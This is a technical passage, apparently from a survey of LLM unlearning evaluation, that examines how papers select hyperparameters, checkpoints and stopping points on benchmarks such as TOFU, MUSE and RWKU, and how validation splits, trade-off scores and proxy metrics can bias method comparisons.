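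Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues (2026) give an example of a proper validation set in *LLM Unbranding*. Their task is to stop a model from naming a brand, or hinting at it through slogans and logos, while still answering questions about the type of product. For each of 20 brands, they wrote 40 forget-side validation prompts, half in the format of the training questions and half in the formats of the main test. The retain side has 100 general instructions and 20 questions about world facts. No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test splits.

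For each brand and each method that changes the weights, they tried five learning rates and one to eight epochs, which makes 40 candidates. They discarded candidates whose answers a judging model rated below 4.5 out of 5, and chose the one with the highest

$$S = 0.25\,(1 - B) + 0.25\,(1 - D) + 0.3\,R + 0.2\,W$$

where B is the share of answers that name the brand, D is the share that hint at it, and R and W are the shares of correct answers on the retain prompts and the world facts.

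Their own method, MUTE, leaves the weights unchanged and searches for a good system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each question). For this method they compared candidates on the training questions instead. That gave MUTE more questions per choice, about 100 forget prompts for each brand instead of 40, but only the other methods were selected using the test formats. Neither difference could explain the result on Llama-3.1-8B, where the model named the brand in 1.2 per cent of answers with MUTE and 39 per cent with the best weight-changing method. But a system prompt, like a filter, removes nothing from the model, and held-out questions of this kind do not reveal that.

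### Unseen examples of the same concept

When the target is a concept, the test data needs new examples of it as well as new wordings. Chew and colleagues' benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 concepts, which are real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Each concept is entirely in the forget set or entirely in the retain set, and has five images for unlearning and ten for testing. The test questions cover the same knowledge in new words, sometimes with different wrong options. The forget score therefore measures whether a model trained to forget five photographs of a landmark also fails on ten others.

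Chew and colleagues plotted accuracy on both sets of images over the course of unlearning. In the run they present as representative, forget-set accuracy was lower on the training images than on the test images, and retain-set accuracy was higher. Measuring either accuracy on the training images therefore makes the method look better than it is. With the same data and settings, the gap was much larger for questions with an image than for questions that named the concept in text. This fits their view that the problem is worse for images, though the RMU and NPO results on the Challenger facts show that it also occurs with text.

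Chew and colleagues choose candidates on the training examples alone, by average retain performance minus average forget performance. This avoids inflating the reported test score, but it can still choose a poor candidate. In an invented example, candidate X scores 60 on the training images and 35 on the test images, while candidate Y scores 52 and 45. Selection on training data picks X. The reported score of 35 is correct, but readers don't learn that the same run produced a model that scores 45. The loss is largest for the methods that overfit most, so a comparison of this kind partly measures how well each method's training score predicts its test score.

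A third split would have revealed Y. Chew and colleagues considered using one but decided that five training images per concept were too few to divide. They recommend a validation set for benchmarks with more images per concept.

This design tests the model only with photographs, so it can miss knowledge that the model reaches by another route. GEMMU also asks questions in text alone. After RMU, Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 2.5 per cent of multiple-choice questions about forget-set images correctly, down from 88.8. When the question named the concept instead, accuracy was 83.9 per cent, compared with 86.3 originally, so the model still had the knowledge but could no longer reach it from the image.

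### Whole forget requests

None of these designs shows whether the chosen settings would work for a different unlearning request. To test that, the experimenter tunes on one forget set and reports results on others.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, held out data in this way for image classifiers that had to forget a random 10 or 50 per cent of their training images. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny tuned each method on a random subset reserved for tuning, then averaged its results over 27 runs, three for each combination of three trained models and three other subsets of the same size. Settings that happened to suit only the tuning subset therefore gain no advantage in the average. The separation is weaker for the 50 per cent forget sets, because two independently drawn halves of a data set share about half their images.

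Random subsets of one image collection are also nearly interchangeable, so settings should transfer between them easily. Unlearning requests to a language model can differ much more. Peleg and colleagues tuned on the Challenger disaster and kept the same settings for the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. On Llama-3.2-3B, gradient difference left 4 per cent of the Challenger facts recoverable when that was the only topic, but an average of 38 per cent across all four topics when they were unlearned one after another. The figure rose from 0 to 14 per cent for JensUn and from 0 to 3 for JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues propose. Some of the decline may come from unlearning in sequence rather than from the new topics, and one method, PDU, improved slightly, from 36 to 33. Still, the ranking changed, with gradient difference far ahead of PDU on the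 tuning topic but behind it on the four-topic average.

The tuning topic, the Challenger disaster, is one of the four topics averaged, so it has a quarter of the weight in the reported score. This matters little for JensUn++, which left 12 per cent of the facts on the last topic and none on the other three. Excluding the tuning topic would raise its average from 3 to 4 per cent. The correction could be large for a method that had overfitted its tuning topic, and reporting the average both ways takes no extra work.

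Holding out requests does not replace holding out questions. If every request is tested with the same kind of direct question, a method that only blocks direct questions will do well on even the held-out requests.

### A metric kept out of tuning

An experimenter can also choose candidates by one metric and report another. When Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods on TOFU, they reported privacy scores but used none of them for tuning, because they had excluded metrics that need a retrained model. The scores come from membership inference attacks, which are attempts to tell whether a text was in the training data. A high score means that the unlearned model responds to the attacks much as the retrained model does.

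Gradient difference came first by the selection score, with 0.87, and SimNPO came sixth, with 0.49. When Dorna and colleagues included privacy in the harmonic mean, SimNPO came first with 0.53 and gradient difference came last with 0.009. Gradient difference had over-unlearned: its forgetting score was 0.97, while the retrained model's was 0.31. The retrained model, with a utility of 0.99, would get a selection score of only about 0.47, so a search guided by that score will choose an over-unlearned model with a higher score over one that matches the retrained model.

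This reversal is the best evidence for keeping a metric out of tuning, but it does not show that gradient difference is the worst of the eight methods. Dorna and colleagues chose its settings with a score that rewards forgetting without limit, and a milder candidate from the same sweep might have had a much better privacy score. The last-place result reflects both the method and the selection score, and separating their effects would require measuring privacy for the rest of the sweep.

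The reserved metric also has to measure something different. Two versions of word overlap on the same questions will rise and fall together, so the second adds almost no protection. Peleg and colleagues kept a set of hostile prompts out of both training and tuning, including questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other jailbreaks. Adding these prompts raised the share of recoverable facts by at most 2 percentage points, which is good evidence that the tuned models were not merely avoiding the forms of question the experimenters had checked.

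### The sampling error of a small split

Questions in a validation split cannot be used in the final test, and forget sets are often small. TOFU has 20 questions per author, and its largest forget set has 400. Setting aside 15 per cent of that set gives 60 questions for validation. The table shows how precise a percentage is when measured on 20, 60 or 400 questions.

| Questions | Standard error at 50% | Usual range around a true 50% | Highest leak rate compatible with no leaks |
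|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 28–72% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 6.5 points | 37–63% | 4.9% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 45–55% | 0.7% |

The usual range covers 95 per cent of samples. The last column applies when a model reveals nothing, the result that unlearning researchers most like to report. If the true leak rate is q, the chance of seeing no leaks in N questions is (1 − q)ᴺ, and the column gives the q at which this chance drops to 5 per cent. A model that shows no leaks on 20 questions could therefore still reveal one answer in eight.

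Even these figures are too optimistic when questions come in groups. A model that has forgotten one fact about an author has often forgotten others, so 20 questions about one author carry less information than 20 questions about 20 authors. If answers about the same author have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and TOFU's 400 questions are worth about 138 independent ones. Paraphrases have the same weakness. The 15 extra wordings in SUITE test each fact much more strictly, but there are still only 25 facts.

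In the validation set of Ożóg and colleagues, a single world-facts question moves the selection score S by 0.01. With mention rates near 40 per cent and world-facts accuracy near 70 per cent, the standard error of S for one brand is roughly 0.04. Applying the same formula to the final test results for Llama-3.1-8B gives about 0.73 for the original model and 0.78 for the best weight-changing method, so the standard error for one brand is nearly as large as the whole benefit of unlearning. Part of this noise cancels because the candidates answer the same prompts, as with the correlated checkpoints in the previous section. The averages over 20 brands are also much steadier than any one brand's choice, but luck probably affected many of the individual choices.

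Tuning for several small forget requests together is easier than tuning for each one separately. TOFU's smallest task is to forget two authors, which gives 40 questions, or 20 each for validation and testing if the experimenter splits them. The experimenter could instead take ten different pairs of authors, score every configuration on five of the pairs, and report results on the other five. This gives 200 questions each for selection and testing, and no request is used for both. Unlearning five pairs takes about as much computing as unlearning ten authors in one request, because the length of a run depends mostly on the size of its forget set. Most of the extra computing is for metrics such as forget quality, which need a separate retrained model for every test pair.

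## Choosing one model from a trade-off between forgetting and utility

Each candidate gets at least two scores, one for forgetting and one for utility, whichever questions the experimenter tunes on. Papers use several rules to choose one candidate based on these scores.

### Why no candidate is simply the best

The numbers in the sweep below are invented. Before unlearning, the model answered 90 per cent of the forget-set questions correctly and had a utility of 0.80. The difference is utility minus forget accuracy. The harmonic mean combines utility with the share of forget-set questions the model gets wrong.

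| Candidate | Forget accuracy | Utility | Difference | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

Only candidate 4 is clearly a bad choice, because candidate 3 has forgotten more and also kept more utility. Among the other five, whichever candidate has forgotten more also has lower utility. These five form the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) places every unlearning method on such a frontier, with two competing goals and no single optimum. Chew and colleagues derive a trade-off of this kind for small changes to the weights, though they concede that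 one of their three assumptions is strong.

Choosing among the five requires deciding how much utility a given amount of forgetting is worth, which no measurement can determine. Someone removing instructions for a nerve agent might accept candidate 6, but someone removing one author's biography from a customer service model almost certainly would not.

### Three rules, three different models

Candidate 6 has the largest difference of averages, which Chew and colleagues compute over six metrics for each set. This rule weights forgetting and utility equally. Candidate 6 scores higher than candidate 5 because it has 0.26 more forgetting and only 0.22 less utility, even though it has lost almost half of the original model's utility.

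A one-for-one trade also depends on the units. If the experimenter divides utility by the original model's 0.80, so that an undamaged model scores 1, candidate 5 gets a difference of 0.52 and candidate 6 gets 0.505. This rescaling changes which model is chosen.

The harmonic mean selects candidate 5. With G for the forgetting score (1 minus forget accuracy) and U for utility, it is

$$H = \frac{2GU}{G+U}$$

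and a small gain in utility is worth (G/U)² times as much as an equal gain in forgetting. At candidate 6 that ratio is (0.98/0.42)² = 5.4, so utility is precious there. At candidate 1 it is only 0.14, and forgetting is what raises the score. The rule therefore avoids extreme candidates and favours those with similar values of G and U. But there is no particular reason to want the two to be similar, since they measure different things on different questions.

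With a utility floor, the experimenter discards every candidate below a minimum utility and picks the remaining one that has forgotten most. This gives candidate 2 if the minimum is 95 per cent of the original utility, or 0.76, and candidate 3 if it is 90 per cent. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses the 95 per cent version on WMDP, measuring utility by accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A floor lets readers know the minimum measured utility of the chosen model, but small measurement errors can decide whether a candidate near the limit is rejected. If the experimenter measures utility on 400 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 0.77 will score below 0.76, and so be rejected, about a third of the time.

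A floor can also be too low to preserve much utility. *ShadowBench* (2026) rejects candidates that produce strings of punctuation or have a perplexity above 100 on ordinary text. A perplexity of 100 means a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens, so the limit excludes collapsed models but not badly damaged ones. From the candidates that pass and no longer give the forgotten answers, the rule then selects the one with the highest perplexity on the forget set. When forgetting and damage increase together, this tends to select a model close to the limit.

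Some papers give no formula. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes choosing the configuration with the sharpest fall in accuracy on the target questions and minimal loss on MMLU. Candidates 2, 3 and 5 could each fit that description, so another experimenter with the same sweep might choose a different model.

All three rules can also favor an over-unlearned model when the goal is to match a retrained one. Suppose the retrained model in this example has a forget accuracy of 0.45 and a utility of 0.80. Its difference is 0.35 and its harmonic mean is 0.65, and candidate 5 scores higher on both. An experimenter using either score would choose an over-unlearned candidate even if the sweep contained an exact copy of the retrained model. A floor would not prevent this, because its second step favors more forgetting without limit.

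Shkabrii and colleagues plot each method's Pareto frontier over all its configurations instead of choosing one model. They pick ranges of settings wide enough to produce both barely altered models and models that reach the target level of forgetting. Readers can then apply whatever floor or exchange rate they like. If the frontiers of two methods cross, neither method is better overall. The luck described earlier still affects frontiers. A candidate may lie on one because its scores came out too high by chance, so a method with more candidates will tend to have a better-looking frontier.

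### Two rankings of the same eight models

Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, the same score they had used to choose a model for each method. Gradient difference ranked first. When they added privacy to the ranking, gradient difference fell to last and SimNPO rose to first.

Each of the three scores combines several measurements. Forgetting is the harmonic mean of four terms, each 1 minus a forget metric: extraction strength, the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly, the probability of a paraphrased answer, and a version of the truth ratio. Utility combines TOFU's utility score with the fluency of answers about forgotten authors, scaled so that the original model scores 1. Privacy combines the results of four membership inference attacks.

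| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Mean of forgetting and utility | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.009 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
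| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

(AltPO trains the model to give plausible invented answers, IdkDPO trains it to prefer a refusal to the true answer, and UNDIAL trains it towards its own predictions with the forgotten tokens made less likely. For the retrained model, the published table prints 0.58 in both rankings, but the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is 0.47.)

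The order changes because the selection score rewards forgetting without limit, while privacy is highest when a model has forgotten as much as the retrained model and falls if it forgets more or less. A membership inference attack can identify a text when the model assigns it an unusually high probability, as happens with memorisation, or an unusually low one, as happens with over-unlearning. Tuning for the selection score therefore makes methods forget more than is best for privacy, especially those that can forget a great deal before utility suffers.

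Other methods show the same pattern as gradient difference. The model's privacy score was 0.10 before unlearning. The top four methods in the first ranking all scored lower, so by this measure their selected models resembled the retrained model less than the original model did.

How far gradient difference falls also depends on the formula. When one of three scores is near zero, their harmonic mean is about three times that score, whatever the other two are. With an ordinary average of the same three scores, SimNPO would still lead with 0.65, but gradient difference would come second with 0.59.

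SimNPO's first place calls for as much caution as gradient difference's last place, because the experiment changed only the score used to rank methods, not the one used to select each method's model. The selected SimNPO model had a forgetting score of 0.32, almost exactly the retrained model's 0.31, but the selection rule did not target that value. A SimNPO candidate with a forgetting score of 0.40 and a utility of 0.70 would have scored higher under the rule, so the grid evidently contained none. With a wider grid, the same rule might have selected an over-unlearned SimNPO model too. Dorna and colleagues say that finding the right selection method is beyond their scope, and they have released their unlearned checkpoints so that others can test alternatives.

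### Tuning on a cheap substitute

Sometimes the reported score takes too much computation to calculate for every candidate, so the experimenter tunes on a score that is easier to compute and hopes that the two agree. To limit computation, *ShadowBench* runs its most demanding tests only on the chosen checkpoints.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) describe such a search in detail in *Learning What to Forget*. They propose ATWU, a method that learns which tokens of a forget-set answer carry the fact and concentrates the unlearning on them. They had GPT-5.4 mini judge the models' answers to reworded questions to measure how much knowledge remained. The judge agreed with human labels on about 96 per cent of a sample of 440.

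The score for each forget-set question comes from the model's most revealing answer across several rewordings, with and without retain-set examples before the question. Forget quality is the percentage fall in the forget-set score after unlearning. Retain degradation is the percentage fall in the average score on retain-set questions. The main score, unlearning quality, is forget quality minus retain degradation, or zero if the result is negative. For ATWU on TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the forget-set score fell from 99.5 to 4.8 and the retain-set score from 67.8 to 65.4, so unlearning quality is 95.2 − 3.5 = 91.7.

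One pass of this final evaluation cost about 180 dollars in fees for the judge. Yüce and colleagues therefore tuned on extraction strength, which needs no judge, taking the retain-set average minus the forget-set average. The search had two stages:

1. On a model with 1 billion parameters, they ran 50 trials per method over all of its settings, starting from the values its original paper recommended. An automatic search used the results so far to pick each new trial.
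2. They moved the best configuration to the 8-billion-parameter model and retuned only the learning rate, in five trials ranging from a fifth to five times the earlier best.

This saves a lot of computation, but it assumes that every setting except the learning rate suits both model sizes. For RMU, the best learning rate rose from about 0.00005 to 0.00022. That is close to the top of the permitted range, so an even higher rate might have worked better.

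For RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, they used the same 3.8-billion-parameter model in both stages and shortened the training in the first stage instead. The first stage ran 20 one-epoch trials at a fixed learning rate, and the second tested five learning rates for the full five epochs. The substitute score for RWKU was word overlap on questions about related facts minus word overlap on forget-set questions.

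They checked the substitutes only afterwards, by judging the selected models and publishing both scores. On TOFU's largest forget set, the rank correlation between the two scores across nine methods works out at 0.75 for the larger model, which is fair agreement, and 0.42 for the smaller one, which is poor. Four of the methods tested on the smaller model show how far apart the scores can be.

| Method | Substitute score | Unlearning quality |
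|---|---|---|
| ATWU | 0.717 | 78.1 |
| FUNDIAL | 0.712 | 35.4 |
| SatImp | 0.704 | 60.7 |
| JensUn | 0.537 | 82.8 |

FUNDIAL, which applies unlearning only to nouns, almost equals ATWU on the substitute but has less than half of ATWU's unlearning quality. JensUn has the best unlearning quality of the four and by far the worst substitute score, although its text had also become very repetitive, which neither score measures. One reason the two scores disagree is that extraction strength requires an exact match to the end of the answer. A model that always completes "Her father was a florist and her mother a judge" correctly except for the last word gets 0, the same as a model with no information about the family.

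This check also omits the comparison that matters most for tuning, which is between candidates in the same sweep. The substitute score was used to pick the best candidate in each method's sweep, but Yüce and colleagues judged only the winners. FUNDIAL may have had a candidate with a slightly lower substitute score and much better unlearning quality. Judging three or four candidates per method, spread over the sweep, would show whether the two scores rise and fall together. If the fees are too high, a random sample of the questions would be enough.

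They overrode the rule once. On RWKU, the best trial for SatImp had a substitute score of 0.485, but its word overlap on forget-set questions was 0.132, which they considered inadequate forgetting. They instead used the next-best trial, which had a score of 0.465 and an overlap of 0.069. This choice looks sensible on its own, and they disclose it. But they kept models for NPO and SimNPO with overlaps of 0.236 and 0.218, so they did not hold every method to the same standard of adequate forgetting. They could have done so by setting a minimum level of forgetting before the search.

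### Mixing weights to equalise utility

Wang and colleagues try to avoid weighing forgetting against utility at all. They bring every unlearned model to about the same utility and then compare forgetting alone, a procedure they call unlearning with control. To adjust a model's utility, they mix its weights with those of the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

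If a weight was 0.20 before unlearning and 0.60 afterwards, then α = 0.25 gives 0.30. At α = 0 the result is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the fully unlearned one. They choose the largest α at which the mixed model still keeps a fraction τ of the original extraction strength on the retain set:

$$\alpha^* = \max\{\alpha : \text{ES}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_{\text{mix}}) > \tau \, \text{ES}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_{\text{original}})\}$$

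Taking the largest α that keeps at least a fraction τ of the original model's retain-set score gives up as little forgetting as possible. For Llama-2-7B, τ was set at 0.90. The original model scored 0.828 on 400 retain-set questions that the unlearning runs had not used, so a mixed model has to score at least 0.745. Retention falls fairly steadily as α rises, so α can be found by repeated halving, starting at 0.5, then moving to 0.75 if the mixed model scores high enough or 0.25 if it doesn't, and so on.

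The table shows their results for forgetting 10 per cent of TOFU with Llama-2-7B. All the numbers are extraction strengths, and lower is better in the last two columns.

| Method | Retain set | Forget set | Forget set, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Gradient difference | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| KL-regularised ascent | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| NPO | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
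| Gradient ascent | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| RMU | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

Mixing makes some comparisons easier. Before mixing, KL-regularised ascent scored 0.03 on the forget set and 0.27 on the retain set, while NPO scored 0.16 and 0.69, so choosing between them required deciding how much utility matters relative to forgetting. After mixing, the two have the same retention, and KL-regularised ascent has forgotten more. On reworded text, however, the three leading methods are practically equal.

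Gradient ascent's retention of 0.70 is below the required 0.745, possibly because the published search procedure returns the last α it tried, whether or not that α passed the test. With an α that passed, gradient ascent would probably have a higher forget-set score, so the error makes the method look better than it should.

Experimenters could also try to equalise utility by retuning each method. Wang and colleagues argue that mixing is better because a model's behaviour changes smoothly with α but abruptly with ordinary settings, and even intensive tuning often fails to reach the desired retention. Retuning also differs from method to method and requires new unlearning runs, while mixing needs only evaluations. This is a convincing case for using mixing to reach a given utility. But methods still need tuning, because even after mixing, gradient difference's score on the forget set ranged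 from 0.10 to 0.78 as its retain weight λ varied from 1 to 100.

They chose those settings using the same data on which they report results. For gradient difference, KL-regularised ascent, NPO and RMU, the rows in the main results match rows in the tuning tables to four decimal places. This is selection leakage, and it could matter especially for gradient difference, which scored 0.098 only at λ = 2. At λ = 1 and 4 it scored 0.29 and 0.32, no better than KL-regularised ascent at its best setting. When the task was to forget 5 per cent of TOFU, the good setting was λ = 4, which scored 0.09, while λ = 2 scored 0.34.

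Wang and colleagues limited the leakage by using one value of λ per method for all three forget-set sizes, so they could not pick the value that happened to score best for each size. As a result, gradient difference leads on the 10 per cent task but trails both KL-regularised ascent (0.10) and NPO (0.11) on the 5 per cent task. The evidence for any ranking of these three methods is much weaker than the evidence that all three are competitive after tuning.

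Dorna and colleagues object that the procedure relies on extraction strength to measure both utility and forgetting. Nobody has shown that this metric captures everything a model knows. It ignores fluency on the forget set and does not detect over-unlearning, which privacy metrics or TOFU's forget quality would reveal. They acknowledge that their own comparison has similar but milder limitations. The objection about over-unlearning is the most serious, given what happened to gradient difference in their second ranking. The retention threshold limits collateral damage, but among models that meet it, a lower forget-set score always counts as better.

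Setting the threshold also still requires a judgement about how much utility matters relative to forgetting. Wang and colleagues write that the ranking on the original wording stays the same as τ varies, but it changes in their results for the 5 per cent task. With Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent comes third of six at τ = 0.4 and τ = 0.6 and last at τ = 0.9. NPO's forget-set score improves from 0.28 to 0.12 when τ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, although a stricter threshold should mean less forgetting, so something besides α probably changed between those runs. A low threshold can also fail to equalise utility. At τ = 0.4, NPO kept a retention of 0.54 while the other methods ended between 0.31 and 0.35, and a comparison on forgetting alone leaves out this difference. Changing α requires no new unlearning run, so an experimenter can report forgetting at several thresholds, such as 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95,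 to show whether the ranking changes.

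## Choosing when to stop

The rules in the previous section can choose among all checkpoints of all configurations at once. Many papers instead fix the configuration first, then use a separate stopping rule to pick the checkpoint. Some of these stopping rules need information that is available only in a benchmark.

### Ten epochs of two methods

The numbers below are invented. Methods A and B start from a model with a forget accuracy of 90 per cent and a utility of 0.70. The retrained model has a forget accuracy of 40 per cent and the same utility. Forget quality is the p-value of the test used in TOFU, and a value above 0.05 means the test does not detect a difference between the unlearned model and the retrained one.

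| Epoch | A: forget accuracy | A: utility | A: forget quality | B: forget accuracy | B: utility | B: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 0.69 | 10⁻¹² | 84 | 0.70 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 2 | 60 | 0.66 | 0.0004 | 76 | 0.69 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 3 | 43 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 68 | 0.68 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 26 | 0.55 | 0.002 | 61 | 0.67 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.47 | 10⁻⁷ | 55 | 0.66 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.40 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 51 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
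| 7 | 5 | 0.34 | 10⁻¹² | 48 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.29 | 10⁻¹³ | 46 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.25 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 45 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.22 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 44 | 0.63 | 0.22 |

If the experimenter reports the tenth epoch, B wins easily, because A has lost more than two thirds of its utility. If each method is reported at the epoch with its highest forget quality, A wins with 0.31 against 0.22. Using each method's last epoch with a utility of at least 0.65 favours B, which has a forget accuracy of 51 per cent against A's 60. Stopping each method when its forget accuracy first falls below 50 per cent gives no clear winner, because A has forgotten slightly more but B has kept slightly more utility.

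Method A matches the retrained model at only one of ten epochs, while method B matches it at four. Someone who had to guess when to stop would be much more likely to match the retrained model with B.

### The same number of epochs for every method

Stopping after a fixed number of epochs requires no measurements, so anyone can do it. In the original TOFU experiments, Maini and colleagues ran all four methods for five epochs at one learning rate. They plotted forget quality and utility over each run, so readers can also see the results at earlier epochs. Even when they extended the runs on the smallest forget set to ten epochs, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05.

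Fixing the number of steps favours slow methods if the number is large and fast methods if it is small. Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, give an example from image classification. They ran an existing method, AGU, and their own variant of it, SRAGU, for 120 steps, and measured the KL divergence between each method's predictions on the forget set and the retrained model's. At step 60 the average divergence was 0.167 for AGU and 0.163 for SRAGU, a negligible difference given standard deviations of about 0.02. By step 120, AGU had worsened to 0.198 while SRAGU was at 0.158, a lead ten times as large as at step 60.

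The effect of an epoch also depends on the kind of knowledge being unlearned. Chew and colleagues ran NPO with identical settings on facts a model had learned in its original training and on invented facts they had added by fine-tuning. Accuracy on the added facts fell sharply within the first epoch, while accuracy on the original facts fell much more slowly. TOFU contains only facts added by fine-tuning, so an epoch count that suits it is probably too low for real-world knowledge.

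Papers that use this rule give a single epoch count in the description of the set-up. Their results tables may then include both collapsed models and models that have hardly changed, and neither is good evidence of what its method can do.

### The epoch with the best forget score

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed NPO, ran each method on TOFU for ten epochs and plotted its results from the epoch with the highest forget quality. They computed forget quality on the forget set itself, so they selected epochs using a score they also reported. On the smallest forget set, they measured forget quality after every gradient step. With gradient ascent, it peaked at the sixth step and then declined drastically.

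Reporting only the peak score favours methods with unstable runs, because it hides how they scored before and after the peak. Here it helped gradient ascent more than NPO, whose forget quality levelled off after several epochs. The NPO variants were still the only methods to exceed a forget quality of 0.05 on the middle-sized forget set, a result made more convincing by the stopping rule's bias towards gradient ascent. But the gradient ascent scores describe models that a deployer would have had little chance of finding. Zhang and colleagues point out that the best time to stop gradient ascent varies from case to case without an obvious pattern.

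If the experimenter uses a metric that rewards only less knowledge, such as forget accuracy, the best-scoring epoch is usually one of the most damaged. In the example, A would be reported with a forget accuracy of 2 per cent and a utility of 0.25 at best.

Selecting checkpoints by forget quality causes an especially strong form of selection leakage. An experimenter who picks the checkpoint with the best of ten forget qualities benefits from luck, but also uses the retrained model to tell when the run is passing that model. A deployer who had a retrained model would use it instead of unlearning. Testing on new questions does not correct for this advantage, because A's third checkpoint really does resemble the retrained model, even though a deployer could not have identified it. Dorna and colleagues exclude forget quality from tuning for this reason.

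The p-value also reacts strongly to small changes. With N forget-set questions, it is roughly

$$p \approx 2e^{-ND^2}$$

where D is the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of truth ratios. For example, if 60 per cent of one model's truth ratios and 50 per cent of the other's lie below some value, and the gap is nowhere larger, D is 0.10. With 200 questions, that gives a forget quality of 0.27. A gap of 0.15 gives 0.02, and 0.20 gives 0.0007. A run can therefore move from a pass to a clear failure while the gap widens by only five percentage points, which is how a good value can last for a single epoch.

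With 40 questions, the same formula gives a forget quality of 0.40 for a gap of 0.20. A rule that stops at a forget quality of 0.05 therefore requires a much closer match on a large forget set than on a small one. This is probably one reason more methods passed the test on TOFU's smallest forget set in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

A high forget quality does not guarantee sensible output either. In the TOFU experiments of *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025), most methods improved greatly on forget quality, but the paper calls this trend potentially misleading. After five epochs, the models trained with gradient ascent and gradient difference repeated the same tokens in reply to various prompts.

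### Thresholds on utility or forgetting

A threshold is easy to apply once chosen. Shi, Lee and colleagues stopped unlearning in MUSE at the first epoch where the model's utility on the retain set fell below the retrained model's. A deployer could not use this threshold, because computing it requires a retrained model.

On the news articles, the original model scored 55.2 and the threshold was 55.0, so the rule allowed almost no loss of utility before stopping. That difference of 0.2 is tiny compared with the 95 per cent confidence interval for the original model's score, which runs from 50.7 to 59.9.

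The published stopping epochs are hard to reconcile with this rule. Three methods ran to the tenth epoch on the news articles and ended with utilities of 44.8, 40.5 and 45.4. Under the rule, their utilities would have had to stay at 55.0 or above for nine epochs and then fall by about 10 to 15 points in the tenth. On the Harry Potter books, the original model's utility of 66.9 was already below the retrained model's 74.5, yet two methods ran for four and five epochs. Perhaps the experimenters measured utility differently when they chose the epochs, but a reader cannot reproduce the stopping points from the rule and the results.

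The results also depend on whether the experimenter takes the first checkpoint below the threshold, as in MUSE, or the last one above it. With a minimum utility of 0.65 in the example, the first checkpoint below the threshold gives A a forget accuracy of 43 per cent and a utility of 0.62, while the last one above it gives 60 per cent and 0.66. For B, the two checkpoints differ by only 3 percentage points of forget accuracy and 0.01 of utility. The choice affects fast methods more, and saving checkpoints more often would reduce the difference.

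Other rules stop the run when the model has forgotten enough. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes a method that changes only some of a model's layers. After each round of unlearning, it measures forgetting, for example with a score for verbatim memorisation, and stops if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise it adds the next most relevant layer to those being changed and continues. The threshold therefore controls both the length of the run and how much of the model changes. A comparison would favour this method if the baselines ran for a fixed number of epochs without similar feedback.

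When all methods stop at the same forgetting threshold, their forget scores end up close together, so the comparison depends mainly on utility. A score far below the threshold usually means the method forgot a lot between two measurements.

Stopping rules can have their own settings. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) monitors how often the original answer token still fails a margin test against a group of k alternative tokens. Raising k makes the test easier to satisfy, so the run stops earlier and the model forgets less, while utility hardly changes. Trying several values of k is a form of tuning, so those trials should count toward the method's search budget.

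*Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) argues that a fixed threshold may be too cautious for one example and too aggressive for another. Its method uses a language model to write answers that imitate how the unlearned model might respond, and adds a penalty when forgetting goes further than these answers suggest. This needs no retrained model, but how well it limits forgetting depends on how accurate the imitated answers are.

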